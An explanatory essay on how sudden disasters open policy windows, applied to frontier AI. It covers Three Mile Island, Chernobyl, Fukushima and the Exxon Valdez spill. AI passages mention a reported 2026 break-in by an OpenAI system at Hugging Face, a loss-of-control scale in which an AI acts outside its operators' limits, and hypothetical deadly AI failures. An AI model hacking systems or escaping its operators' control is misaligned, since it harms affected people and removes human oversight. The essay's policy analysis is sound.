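# Disaster-driven regulation as a route to rules against AI catastrophe

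## How a sudden disaster can change what governments regulate

Disaster-driven regulation is the making of new rules in response to a sudden harm, such as an industrial accident or a terrorist attack. Two American cases are often cited, including in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led to changes in aviation security worldwide. The pattern now interests people worried about catastrophes from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Years of warnings from researchers led to little government action. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), some AI security experts had come to think that only a "Three Mile Island for AI", after the American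 nuclear accident of 1979, would create enough public pressure for governments to act.

Before a disaster, political incentives favour leaving a rare and severe hazard unregulated. Suppose a safety rule would prevent one refinery explosion every fifty years. It would make thousands of people slightly safer, but those it saved would never know. A few firms would pay for it every year, and they can read the draft, hire lobbyists and attend the hearing. The future victims and their families would have the strongest reason to campaign for the rule, but they have not yet been harmed. An official who pushed the rule through would get little credit for the absence of explosions, because there were none just before the rule either.

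Such an arrangement, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called a policy monopoly, can last for decades. A settled group controls both how people define an issue and who gets access to the institutions that decide it. Their 1993 theory of punctuated equilibrium holds that policy barely moves for long periods and then changes in a burst when new actors get into those institutions (Signé 2026, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Brookings Institution). Baumgartner and Jones also noticed that more attention to an issue usually means more criticism, so a surge of attention tends to hurt whoever is in charge. This explains why policy changes in bursts, but not why a burst produces one law rather than another. For that, most scholars turn to John Kingdon.

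### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy and published the results in 1984 as *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He borrowed from an earlier theory, the "garbage can" model, in which solutions drift around an organisation looking for problems to solve. In Kingdon's version three streams flow through government, each largely indifferent to the others:

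- The problem stream holds the conditions that people think government should do something about. Officials notice them through indicators (statistics such as the crime rate), through feedback on existing programmes, and through crises and disasters.
- The policy stream holds the proposals. Analysts, academics, civil servants and lobbyists work on them, often for years, and the ones that survive tend to be technically workable and affordable.
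- The politics stream holds the national mood, election results, the balance of parties and the pressure from interest groups.

Major change becomes possible in a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political climate coincide. A finished bill can go unpassed for a decade because nobody in power cares about the problem it addresses, and even a problem that gets heavy news coverage may have no workable solution.

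Someone has to put effort into attaching a chosen proposal to a problem when a window opens. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs and described them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". They may be elected officials, lobbyists, academics or determined citizens. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024) starts from Kingdon's description and cites three requirements for success from the political scientist Paul Cairney: a persuasive story about the problem, a moment when policymakers will listen, and a solution that is available before the entrepreneur draws attention to the problem. An advocate who starts drafting a solution after the disaster may well finish after the window has closed.

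*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes how supporters and opponents of regulation use the period after a disaster. Supporters hurry to link a proposal they already have to the event, while opponents try to delay action until alarm gives way to a sober look at what the remedy would cost. Delay is a reasonable strategy because public concern about most issues fades on its own once the cost of a solution becomes clear.

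Kingdon's model does not require a proposal to fit the event. When a policy window opens, a proposal can pass if someone has it ready and can plausibly connect it to the problem. Petridou and colleagues cite an account of how George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the political climate after September 11 to argue that Saddam Hussein was linked to Al-Qaeda and that the United States should therefore invade Iraq.

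### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon called the push that a disaster gives to a problem a "focusing event", but he used the term loosely. It covered crises, policymakers' personal experiences, and symbols that suddenly catch on. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. The political scientist Thomas Birkland wanted something that researchers could measure. In *After Disaster* (1997), he studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and arrived at a narrower definition with five elements.

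1. The event is sudden. Nobody has time to get used to it. DeLeo and colleagues add that suddenness, together with the claim that no one could have seen the event coming, consistently makes events more influential.
2. It is relatively rare. Harms that happen daily, like road deaths, become part of the background.
3. It does harm, or it reveals the possibility of greater harm in future.
4. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or a community of interest, such as a stretch of coast or the passengers of an airline. There are particular people to interview and to compensate.
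5. Policymakers and the public learn of it at about the same time. Officials and firms therefore get no head start in which to prepare an explanation.

Birkland called an event of this sort a *potential* focusing event, because whether it focuses attention becomes clear only afterwards. Birkland looked for the effects over the following two years. The theory can therefore explain why a past event mattered, but it cannot predict which future event will. There is also some risk of circular reasoning when a writer picks out the disasters that changed the law and then credits their focusing power.

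A disaster tends to turn a harm that used to be an estimate in a report into something people can see. Journalists cover it heavily if there are vivid pictures and sympathetic victims, such as the oil-soaked wildlife in Alaska. Groups that had been campaigning without an audience find one, and people hurt by the event form new groups. They argue that government action would have prevented the event or made it less severe. Legislators hold hearings, where survivors and outside critics now testify alongside the industry and its regulator, who used to be almost the only witnesses. Defenders of the existing rules, who would rather keep the dispute small, have to account for a visible failure, and the policy monopoly starts to weaken.

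By 2019 Birkland thought this account "at best incomplete". Birkland wrote that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but they do not create new policies by themselves or guarantee any change. A large disaster also becomes a symbol that each side interprets to suit itself, which leads to a framing contest over what caused the event, who is to blame and what should follow. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events tended not to open policy windows, which opened instead after experience with a problem had accumulated. Signé, summarising Birkland's work, lists three factors that seem to determine whether change follows: existing public interest in the subject, clarity about the event's causes and harms, and organised groups ready to mobilise. Advocates can build public interest and organised groups in advance, but clarity depends a good deal on the event.

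A slow-building crisis, which Petridou and colleagues call a "creeping" one, resembles a focusing event but works differently. It takes a long time to develop and has no obvious end. People adjust to it as it grows, and they don't all discover the problem on the same day. DeLeo and colleagues argue on these grounds that COVID-19 does not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, although commentators called it one from the start.

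An indicator is a number that changes over time, such as the unemployment rate or the count of people with a disease. Experts usually find an indicator persuasive long before the public does. The steady rise in what AI models can do is an indicator. The line between an indicator and a sudden shock is blurry. Case counts in the 2014 Ebola epidemic climbed so fast that, in the view of DeLeo and colleagues, they acted much like a sudden shock.

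Near misses are harder to classify. Birkland's definition can include them, since an event may qualify by revealing a possible future harm. But a near miss leaves no victims to testify and often no pictures. People can also interpret it as evidence either that disaster came frighteningly close or that the safeguards worked.

The paper *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public reactions to ChatGPT, stretches the term further to include product launches, public prototypes and presentations by chief executives. People do pay attention to these events and argue about the future in response. But a launch doesn't give campaigners an injury or a failed rule to point to, and Birkland's mechanism depends mostly on those.

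### Warning shots

In debates about AI, the more common term is "warning shot", meaning an AI event alarming enough to reveal a larger future danger but limited enough that society can still respond. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, Kokotajlo (2020) gave an early definition of the term as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people, including governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risks from AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) adds that earlier warning shots are better, other things equal, because they are easier to control and leave more time to understand them.

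Warning shots and focusing events overlap but are not the same. An oil spill is itself the harm that an oil-spill law addresses, so nobody has to infer a different danger from it. A warning shot must be a small failure that gives people reason to worry about a much larger one that has never happened, and it must leave time to act. It need not be public. An alarming laboratory result that convinced researchers and officials but received no press coverage would be a warning shot for them but not a focusing event.

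Much of the difficulty is in getting from a small disaster to rules against a larger danger. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the If Anyone Builds It online companion to a 2025 book on superintelligence, gives the example of a terrorist who makes a bioweapon with AI. AI companies could respond that the problem was the wrong people having AI, and that the companies should be allowed to build a better AI for pandemic defence. Almost everyone would notice the disaster, but drawing that lesson from it might speed up the development of the superintelligence that the book warns about.

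*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong, contains a checklist for whether an AI event would produce an effective response. Some of its conditions resemble Birkland's, such as that the event should be sudden and make a strong impression. Others are specific to AI. People must attribute the harm to AI and respond with hostility to further development, not with enthusiasm for more AI as a defence. The essay's best evidence on what makes an impression comes from two ordinary cyberattacks. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They did no physical damage and never reached the pipeline's controls, but the shutdown led to petrol queues and panic buying, and the White House got involved. In 2015 a more sophisticated attack cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people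 outside the security profession remember it.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has tried to identify the point at which time to respond runs out. Its report *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets out a scale for loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits set by its operators and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Level 0 is normal operation, level 1 covers signs that appear only in research settings, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the report, explains that the difference between levels 3 and 4 is whether people can still reverse the situation. By that test, an event that people cannot reverse is too serious to serve as a warning shot, however much attention it gets.

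Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, raises a more basic objection to the term "warning shot" in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, arguing that a disaster does not become one on its own. Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. The first hospital blames a power cut and another blames bad firmware, and by the time investigators find the real cause, most of the public has lost interest. A reader's comment under the essay quotes the writer Gwern as saying that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who already accept the danger take the disaster as confirmation, while others see it as a bug that has since been fixed.

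Even a large AI disaster might do little to change sceptics' minds. According to a study cited in the LessWrong post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25% after a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. This is a forecast of how people would react to an imaginary event, and real deaths might move them more. Still, it is a reason to be careful with the term "warning shot". When the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, told policymakers to view the 2026 break-in by an OpenAI system at the AI company Hugging Face as "a clear warning shot", it was recommending an interpretation as well as describing an event.

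### Attention, bills, laws and safety

People who say that a disaster "led to regulation" can mean very different things. Four outcomes are worth keeping apart, as steps on a scale:

1. Attention. Journalists, the public and politicians talk about the problem more than they did.
2. A proposed bill. Someone with the power to do so formally introduces a rule.
3. An enacted rule. The legislature passes it, or an agency adopts it with binding force.
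4. A rule that lowers the risk. The harm becomes less likely or less severe than it would have been without the rule.

The process that leads from an event to new regulation can stall at any step. Attention is the easiest step to reach and to measure. DeLeo and colleagues measured it by counting entries in the *Congressional Record* and stories in the *New York Times*. They cite American school shootings, which get intense attention but seldom lead to policy change, partly because rival advocates fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem.

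Turning a bill into law is a separate task from getting it onto the agenda. Signé describes a refinement of Kingdon's theory that splits the policy window in two. In the agenda window, a problem is matched with a proposal. In the decision window, the proposal's passage depends on party numbers and on anyone who holds a veto, and its supporters need bargaining skills that the original campaigners may not have.

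The last step gets the least scrutiny. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law is not evidence that policymakers have learned anything, since many post-disaster laws give existing institutions more money without any review of whether those institutions work. Petridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of learning. The first is about policy tools, as when the United States moved airport screening from private firms to the federal government after September 11. The second is about the problem itself. The third is purely political, and consists of advocates getting better at arguing for what they already wanted. This third kind can get a proposal enacted without reducing the hazard.

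Rare hazards also make the fourth step hard to check. If a type of accident happens once in thirty years on average, any given decade has roughly a 70% chance of passing without one, even if the new rule does nothing. A decade without such an accident is therefore weak evidence that the rule worked. Better evidence has to come from smaller accidents of the same type, inspections, or equipment tests. A catastrophe that has never happened has no earlier accident rate to compare with.

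## Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The phrase "Three Mile Island for AI" comes from an accident on 28 March 1979, when a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died and little radiation escaped, but the accident changed how the United States regulates and runs nuclear power. Seven years later a reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded and spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe. Governments adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months. Both responses drew heavily on existing institutions and powers.

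### A small release and a large reaction

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m., when pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators that carry heat away from the reactor core. The reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam. A control-room instrument indicated that the valve was closed. No instrument showed how much water covered the core, so the operators relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. That level was high, and they wrongly concluded that the core had plenty of water. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. In *Three Mile Island* (2004), the historian J. Samuel Walker reports that about half of the core melted, though investigators found no strong evidence of melting until 1985.

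The containment building around the reactor held nearly all of the dangerous material. The core contained an estimated 64 million curies of radioactive iodine, and fewer than 20 reached the atmosphere. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about one millirem, compared with about six from a chest X-ray. Most later studies of cancer rates near the plant found no clear effect, although a team from the University of North Carolina disputed this in 1997.

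The public reaction was far greater than the size of the radioactive release warranted. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a dangerous fault at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. During the crisis, NRC experts feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode. They were wrong, but did not establish this until the fifth day. The governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave the area, and about 140,000 people left. In May at least 65,000 people in Washington attended the largest rally against nuclear power the country had seen.

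Public support for building more nuclear plants fell sharply, but most people still opposed closing all the existing ones. Walker cites a New York Times–CBS survey in which approval of building more plants fell from 69% in July 1977 to 46% in April 1979. In a Gallup survey taken the same month, 65% of respondents opposed closing all the reactors in operation.

Three Mile Island left no victims to testify, but the experts' visible confusion seems to have had some of the effect on the public that victims' testimony normally has. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner at the time, later said that what shook the public most was seeing the experts "scratching their heads because they didn't know what to do". The accident also lasted for days, so reporters and residents could follow the confusion as it happened. An AI incident that engineers contain within an hour and explain a month later would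 lack both the visible confusion and the long duration.

### What the Kemeny Commission found

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of twelve people under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, and gave it six months. The White House excluded anyone with strong views for or against nuclear power. The commission delivered its report, with 44 recommendations, in October 1979.

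The commission concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. It put only part of the blame on the operators, whose training was shallow and who faced misleading instruments and more alarms than anyone could make sense of. Time reported in *Energy*, its 1979 article on the commission's findings, that the plant's training programme had complied with the NRC's rules, so regulation of operator training already existed but was too weak.

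The industry also had warnings two years before Three Mile Island. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, much as one later did at Three Mile Island, but an operator closed a backup valve in time. The same year the engineer Carlyle Michelson drafted an analysis of how the water level in the pressurizer could mislead operators about the amount of coolant in the core. Both the NRC and Babcock and Wilcox, which had designed the reactors, received drafts and did little with them. Neither effectively warned other plants about Davis-Besse.

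In the *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979), the commission blamed this on attitudes. It found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not made overall safety its main concern. The NRC could label a fault that affected many plants "generic" and then license an individual plant without resolving it. The commission also noted that earlier recommendations for safer plants had achieved little, and doubted that new ones would do better if the same organisations carried them out with the same habits.

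Carter's staff and the agencies concerned endorsed 38 of the Kemeny Commission's 44 recommendations. They opposed the proposal to replace the five NRC commissioners with a single administrator, partly because key members of Congress would not support it, and Carter settled for giving the NRC chairman more power. A ban on new construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority within the Kemeny Commission.

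### Changes at the regulator and in the industry

Most of the reforms did not need a new law. An NRC official responding to the report expected to carry out nearly all of its recommendations under the agency's existing authority, and planned to ask Congress for only a few changes. When the accident happened, the NRC already had licensing powers, inspectors and the authority to shut plants down, so it could act while public concern was still high. A government that wanted to follow this model for AI but had no such agency would have to spend that time setting one up.

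Some changes came quickly. The NRC installed direct telephone lines to every operating plant, because communication had been very poor in the first days of the crisis. It set up an office to collect and analyse reports of malfunctions from all plants, so that an incident like the one at Davis-Besse would be harder to overlook. It expanded a programme, begun in 1977, that stations inspectors permanently at reactors. Senior operators faced stricter licensing requirements, and training made more use of simulators, which imitate a working control room. An NRC task force called for instruments that directly show the coolant level and the position of the relief valve, the two facts the operators had lacked. New requirements followed for how easily staff could read their instruments.

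Emergency planning caused more trouble. In 1979 the NRC drew two zones around each plant. Authorities had to plan for direct exposure to radiation within about ten miles and for contaminated food within about fifty. A rule of August 1980 then made a satisfactory emergency plan a condition of any new operating licence. The industry and many members of Congress objected that a state or county could now block a reactor by refusing to plan for an accident. The Senate three times narrowly rejected proposals to let the federal government write the plan instead. The fear proved reasonable when Suffolk County, New York, refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham reactor in the 1980s. The utility finished building the plant, but it never entered commercial service.

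The industry also moved to regulate itself. The Kemeny Commission had argued that meeting government rules does not guarantee safety and that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". By then utility executives were already setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million. Its staff visit plants, rate them against its standards and report their findings to the executives in charge. INPO had few formal powers, so it relied largely on embarrassing poor performers in front of their peers.

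The utilities had a strong reason to pay for this. Another serious accident at any plant could have ruined all of them, which is why Rees's book is titled *Hostages of Each Other*. They also wanted to keep the NRC out of managing their companies. In the 1980s the NRC endorsed INPO's system for accrediting training programmes but continued to monitor whether it worked.

INPO worked alongside the NRC, however. In 1987 the NRC discovered that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. The NRC shut the plant for two years, while INPO pressed the company's board until it replaced the chief executive. It is hard to tell from this case how much INPO's peer pressure would have achieved without a regulator that could close the plant. People who propose an INPO for AI companies should probably assume that it would need such a regulator too. They should also check whether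 AI companies would all suffer after one company's accident, as the utilities would have, or whether customers would move to a competitor.

### Did the reactors become safer?

No American commercial reactor has had another accident like Three Mile Island, but meltdowns are too rare for that to show much, so economists have studied smaller failures. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by accident*, estimated the risk that a running reactor would have to shut down unexpectedly, using data on more than 5,000 periods of operation at 47 American reactors from 1976 to 1991.

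These shutdowns matter because more than 70% of them began with a "scram", in which control rods drop rapidly into the core to stop the nuclear reaction. A scram at high power puts great strain on equipment and may cause further failures. Each scram is also another time when the safety system could fail.

The economists used a proportional hazards model because a count of shutdowns per year would mislead. A reactor that is already closed for repairs cannot shut down unexpectedly, and the risk also depends on how long a reactor has been running and how recently it had major maintenance. The model assumes that all reactors share a basic curve of risk over time since their last restart, and that a multiplier for each plant in each period raises or lowers this curve. Comparing the multipliers shows how much the risk changed, after adjusting for maintenance and for the early problems of new plants.

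Average risk fell to 80% of its 1976–79 level in 1980–85 and to 51% in 1986–91 (statistical margin 46% to 56%). The improvement came mostly at the plants that started out worst. The Palisades plant in Michigan, for example, went from 2.13 times the original average to 0.89 times. Between the first period and the last, risk fell by a statistically significant amount at 27 of the 47 plants and did not rise significantly at any.

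This is good evidence that the plants ran better, but weaker evidence that the new rules were the reason. Every American reactor came under the reforms at about the same time, so there was no unreformed group to compare them with. Operators were also gaining experience, and utilities had a financial reason to avoid unplanned shutdowns, even harmless ones. Most of the fall came after 1985, which is consistent with better training taking years to show results, but also with ordinary learning. Still, David and colleagues point out that the number of training staff rose eightfold between 1979 and 1989, while the number of plants rose by only two-thirds.

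The trend continued into the 2000s. According to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, the country's reactors had more than 500 unplanned scrams in 1985 and about 50 in 2007. "Significant events", a category that includes degraded safety equipment and shutdowns with complications, fell from almost 2.5 per reactor to 0.1. These figures begin six years after the accident, so they cannot show what changed because of it. But together with the 1996 study, they make it likely that Three Mile Island led to rules that lowered the risk, a conclusion the evidence does not support for most disasters.

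### The price, and the decline before 1979

Annual reactor orders had fallen by more than 90% before the accident at Three Mile Island, although many people remember it as the accident that ended the building of nuclear plants in the United States. Utilities ordered 106 reactors between 1971 and 1973, or about 35 a year, but only 11 from 1975 to 1978, or fewer than three a year.

Walker traces the slump to the energy crisis that began in 1973. Expensive fuel drained the utilities' funds, inflation raised the cost of borrowing, and demand for electricity grew much more slowly than forecasters had expected. These problems affected nuclear plants more than coal plants because nuclear plants cost more to build. By late 1975 utilities had postponed 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine. A year before the accident, Business Week wrote that the industry might collapse.

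The accident made things worse. After it, no utility executive would consider ordering a reactor. The NRC stopped issuing licences while it worked out its reforms, and the new requirements added significantly to the cost of plants in operation and under construction. Utilities had cancelled 28 plants by early 1985, some nearly complete. Walker attributes this to weak demand, high interest rates, overspending, protests and very poor construction work, as well as regulation. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, add that after the accident, the state and local bodies that set electricity prices more often refused to let utilities recover their operating costs from customers.

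The owner of Three Mile Island lost more than most companies do after a disaster. The cleanup cost about $1 billion and took until 1990. The station's undamaged reactor stood idle for more than six years while regulators, courts and neighbours argued about whether the company was fit to run it.

There were also some gains. American reactors produced power 50–60% of the time in the 1970s and about 70% a decade later, so plants that survived the reforms became better businesses. Utilities had been turning from nuclear power to coal since before the accident, and air pollution from coal kills people. A full account of the reforms' effect on safety would have to include any extra coal that Americans burned because of them. The evidence here is not enough to determine the net effect on safety, but it does rule out the simple story that one accident and an overreaction by the regulator destroyed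 a healthy industry.

### Chernobyl and the two conventions

The accident at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 happened during a safety test. Operators had turned off the emergency cooling system and withdrawn nearly all the control rods, and lost control of the reactor. Explosions blew the roof off the building, which had no containment structure like the one at Three Mile Island. About 7 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped. Thirty-one plant employees and emergency workers died soon afterward, and the authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year.

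The Soviet government did not tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident. On 28 April workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected unusually high radiation, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden demanded an explanation. Governments in Sweden, Poland, Germany, Austria and Hungary ordered farmers to destroy some milk, meat or crops. No general treaty required the Soviet Union to warn them. Three Mile Island, by contrast, had exposed faults that the United States could mostly correct alone, and there had been little demand for a treaty.

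The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body linked to the United Nations, was ready to fill the gap. The Soviet Union and the Western powers were already members, so nobody had to persuade either side to attend a conference called by the other. The agency's staff included nuclear engineers and treaty lawyers. They could start from voluntary guidelines the agency had published in the two years before Chernobyl, which covered helping a country after a nuclear accident and telling neighbours about a radioactive release that could cross a border.

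Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and worried member states pushed for action. Government experts met in Vienna in July and August and drafted two treaties. In late August, Soviet officials gave a detailed account of the accident at another meeting there. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, a special session of the agency's member states adopted both treaties.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a government to inform the IAEA and any country that might be affected when an accident could send significant radiation across a border. The government must give the time, place and nature of the accident and supply further information as it becomes available. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets out how a country can ask for help, who directs the helpers and who pays. A country that receives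 a request must reply promptly, but it doesn't have to provide help.

The conventions left out a great deal:

- They set no standards for how a country designs or operates its reactors, so they did nothing directly to prevent another explosion.
- They gave the IAEA no right to inspect plants and no penalties to impose on a government that kept quiet.
- Accidents with nuclear weapons fell outside the duty to notify. Governments may report them, but only if they choose to.
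- The notification treaty does not define a "significant" release with a number, which leaves the first judgement to the government with the most to hide.
- Neither treaty made the Soviet Union compensate anyone for the damage.

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety eight years after Chernobyl, but it relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports. Plant operators acted sooner, founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. It copied the system of visits by experts from other plants used by INPO, which Americans had created after the milder accident at Three Mile Island.

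### Fukushima, and what governments would not sign

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power needed to cool the reactors at Fukushima in Japan, and three of them melted down. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear events, as Chernobyl had. This time the IAEA's members adopted a non-binding Action Plan, which encouraged governments to reassess their plants and invite foreign experts to inspect them. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have pushed countries to upgrade older reactors. In 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

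Fukushima led to no new treaty partly because the wind carried most of its fallout over the Pacific, so other countries suffered little, and partly because the easy treaties already existed. The obvious remaining gap after 2011 was in safety standards, and binding standards would have cost money at hundreds of existing plants. Governments had avoided the same commitment in 1986. Although Chernobyl led to two treaties and Fukushima to none, neither accident quickly produced binding rules on how to build and run a reactor.

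### Five conditions for an international agreement

AI governance researchers have used cases like these to ask when an AI warning shot would lead to an international agreement. One proposal holds that this is more likely if five conditions are in place:

1. An existing institution has the technical knowledge and the standing to bring governments together.
2. The cause of the event is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
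4. The political interests of the main governments point the same way.
5. Somebody has a workable solution ready.

The three nuclear accidents compare as follows.

| Condition | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | IAEA | IAEA | IAEA |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes, once Moscow admitted it | Yes |
| Cross-border harm | None | Severe | Slight |
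| Political alignment | Little interest in a treaty | Strong on notification and assistance | Weak on binding standards |
| Solution ready | Mostly national | Voluntary guidelines to build on | Proposals for stricter standards |
| International result | Voluntary programmes | Two binding conventions | Non-binding Action Plan |

Cross-border harm best matches the outcomes. An institution and a clear cause were present in all three cases, so this comparison cannot show whether either one mattered. The argument that the institution mattered depends on imagining 1986 without the IAEA. It is plausible, since the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 took 14 months even with an unusually fast procedure, and negotiators spent nine years on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A new forum would also have needed the trust of both sides in the Cold War.

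The history of the voluntary guidelines is a better test of the first and last conditions. By early 1985 the IAEA and its guidelines were both in place, but governments made the guidelines binding only after Chernobyl. Preparation was not enough without the accident, but the preparation very probably explains why the treaties took five months instead of several years. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, also drew on years of groundwork.

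Political alignment is the hardest condition to apply, because it explains nothing if the only evidence that governments' interests were aligned is that they signed an agreement. There is some independent evidence of alignment in 1986, since Mikhail Gorbachev's government had begun to promote openness and needed to repair its reputation. But the content of the treaties was probably as important. Governments agreed to share information and to answer requests for help, which demanded little of them. The five conditions leave out how much an agreement demands, and Fukushima suggests that this belongs on the list. There are too few cases and too many conditions to tell how much each one matters.

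An AI accident would probably cause harm across borders, because the same model can run in dozens of countries at once. Its cause would be harder to establish than the source of radioactive fallout, which can be traced to a reactor. A failure in a power grid or a financial market might come from the model, the company that deployed it or an attacker. No international AI body has the IAEA's combination of technical staff, broad membership and experience in drafting treaties. If the nuclear pattern holds, a rule requiring governments to tell each other about serious AI incidents could pass within months. Binding limits on how companies develop frontier AI seem less likely to pass, because they resemble the reactor standards that governments declined to adopt after both Chernobyl and Fukushima.

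## The Exxon Valdez spill and the Oil Pollution Act

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Eight days earlier Walter Jones, who chaired the House Merchant Marine and Fisheries Committee, had introduced a bill on who should pay for oil spills. Wallenberg (1991) reports in *Great Expectations* that Robert Davis, one of the bill's supporters, argued that Congress should act before a major spill occurred. Jones's committee had approved some version of the bill in every Congress since the mid-1970s, but none had become law. This one, with important changes, became the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

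### Fourteen years of failed bills

Under federal law at the time, a spill could cost far more than anyone had to pay. *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989) traces the rules back to 1970, when Congress responded to two big spills of the late 1960s by making polluters pay for cleanup up to a limit. By 1989 the limit for a tanker was $150 per gross ton, a measure of a ship's size, so the owner of a 50,000-ton ship owed at most $7.5 million. The main federal cleanup fund held $7.3 million that June, when Exxon had already spent more than $200 million in Prince William Sound.

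The Ford administration had proposed a single national scheme in 1975. Spillers would pay for cleanup and damage whether or not they were at fault, up to a higher limit, and a fund financed by a small fee on each barrel of oil would cover the rest. Most members of Congress liked the idea, but they disagreed about how it should work:

- Federal preemption, a national law's displacement of state laws on the same subject, caused the most trouble. Several states had their own cleanup funds and liability rules. The House bill of 1976 would have barred people from suing under state law for damage that the federal scheme covered. Jones thought one national system would be simpler for shippers, insurers and victims, while states worried that the federal scheme would be inadequate.
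- Liability limits divided the two chambers. Jones's committee considered unlimited liability for cleanup in 1976 and rejected it as uninsurable. Ten years later the Senate passed a bill with no limit for ships at all.
- Two international conventions on tanker spills offered compensation, but only up to a ceiling. Jones's committee left them out of its 1976 bill because it thought the ceilings too low. In 1983 it put them in, though it still thought so, to strengthen the position of American negotiators who wanted higher ones. Negotiators raised the ceilings in 1984, but joining would still have meant giving up stricter American laws.

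In 1976 a second House committee, Public Works, took no action on the bill. That December the tanker *Argo Merchant* grounded off Nantucket and leaked about 8.5 million gallons of oil. The House passed a new bill nine months later by 322 votes to 59. The Senate did not pass its version until ten days before the session ended in October 1978, which left no time to reconcile the two.

The House tried again in 1980 and passed its bill by 288 to 11. By then the discovery of buried toxic waste at Love Canal, in New York State, had drawn Congress's attention to hazardous waste. Jones and his allies attached the oil provisions to the waste bill, but negotiators dropped them after Senate leaders promised to act quickly in the next Congress. Republicans then took control of the Senate, so the leaders who had made the promise could no longer keep it. The waste law took over the oil fund's nickname,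 "Superfund".

The Reagan administration opposed the oil bill from 1981 until 1984. In 1986 the House offered to leave state funds alone, but the Senate passed a bill by George Mitchell of Maine that preempted no state law, and talks failed in the last minutes of the session. Congress did enact one part of the scheme, a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to pay for the fund. The tax would take effect only if the rest of the scheme became law by a deadline, which Congress later moved to the end of 1990. When the *Exxon Valdez* hit the reef, Congress had still not passed the rest.

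The *Argo Merchant* had spilled about three-quarters as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez* later did, so size alone does not explain why the second spill ended the deadlock. ITOPF, which advises on ship-source pollution, ranks the *Exxon Valdez* only 36th by size among tanker spills since 1967 (*Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025*). The difference was probably where the oil went. Wind and currents took most of the *Argo Merchant*'s oil out to sea. The Alaskan spill fouled 1,300 miles of coast and killed thousands of birds and other animals (Doyle and Jacobs, 2019, *30 years later, Exxon Valdez's legacy still gushes*). Birkland credits public outrage at this highly visible damage with ending the fourteen-year deadlock, and contrasts the damage with the intangible effects of Three Mile Island.

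### From the spill to the signature

Mitchell introduced a new Senate bill on 4 April, and the Senate passed its legislation four months later. More accidents kept the subject in the news. Over two days in June, ships spilled oil off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and near Houston, according to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline from the federal ocean agency NOAA. Jones wrote that members of Congress had once argued from the possibility of a spill but now said, "Look at what happened in Alaska."

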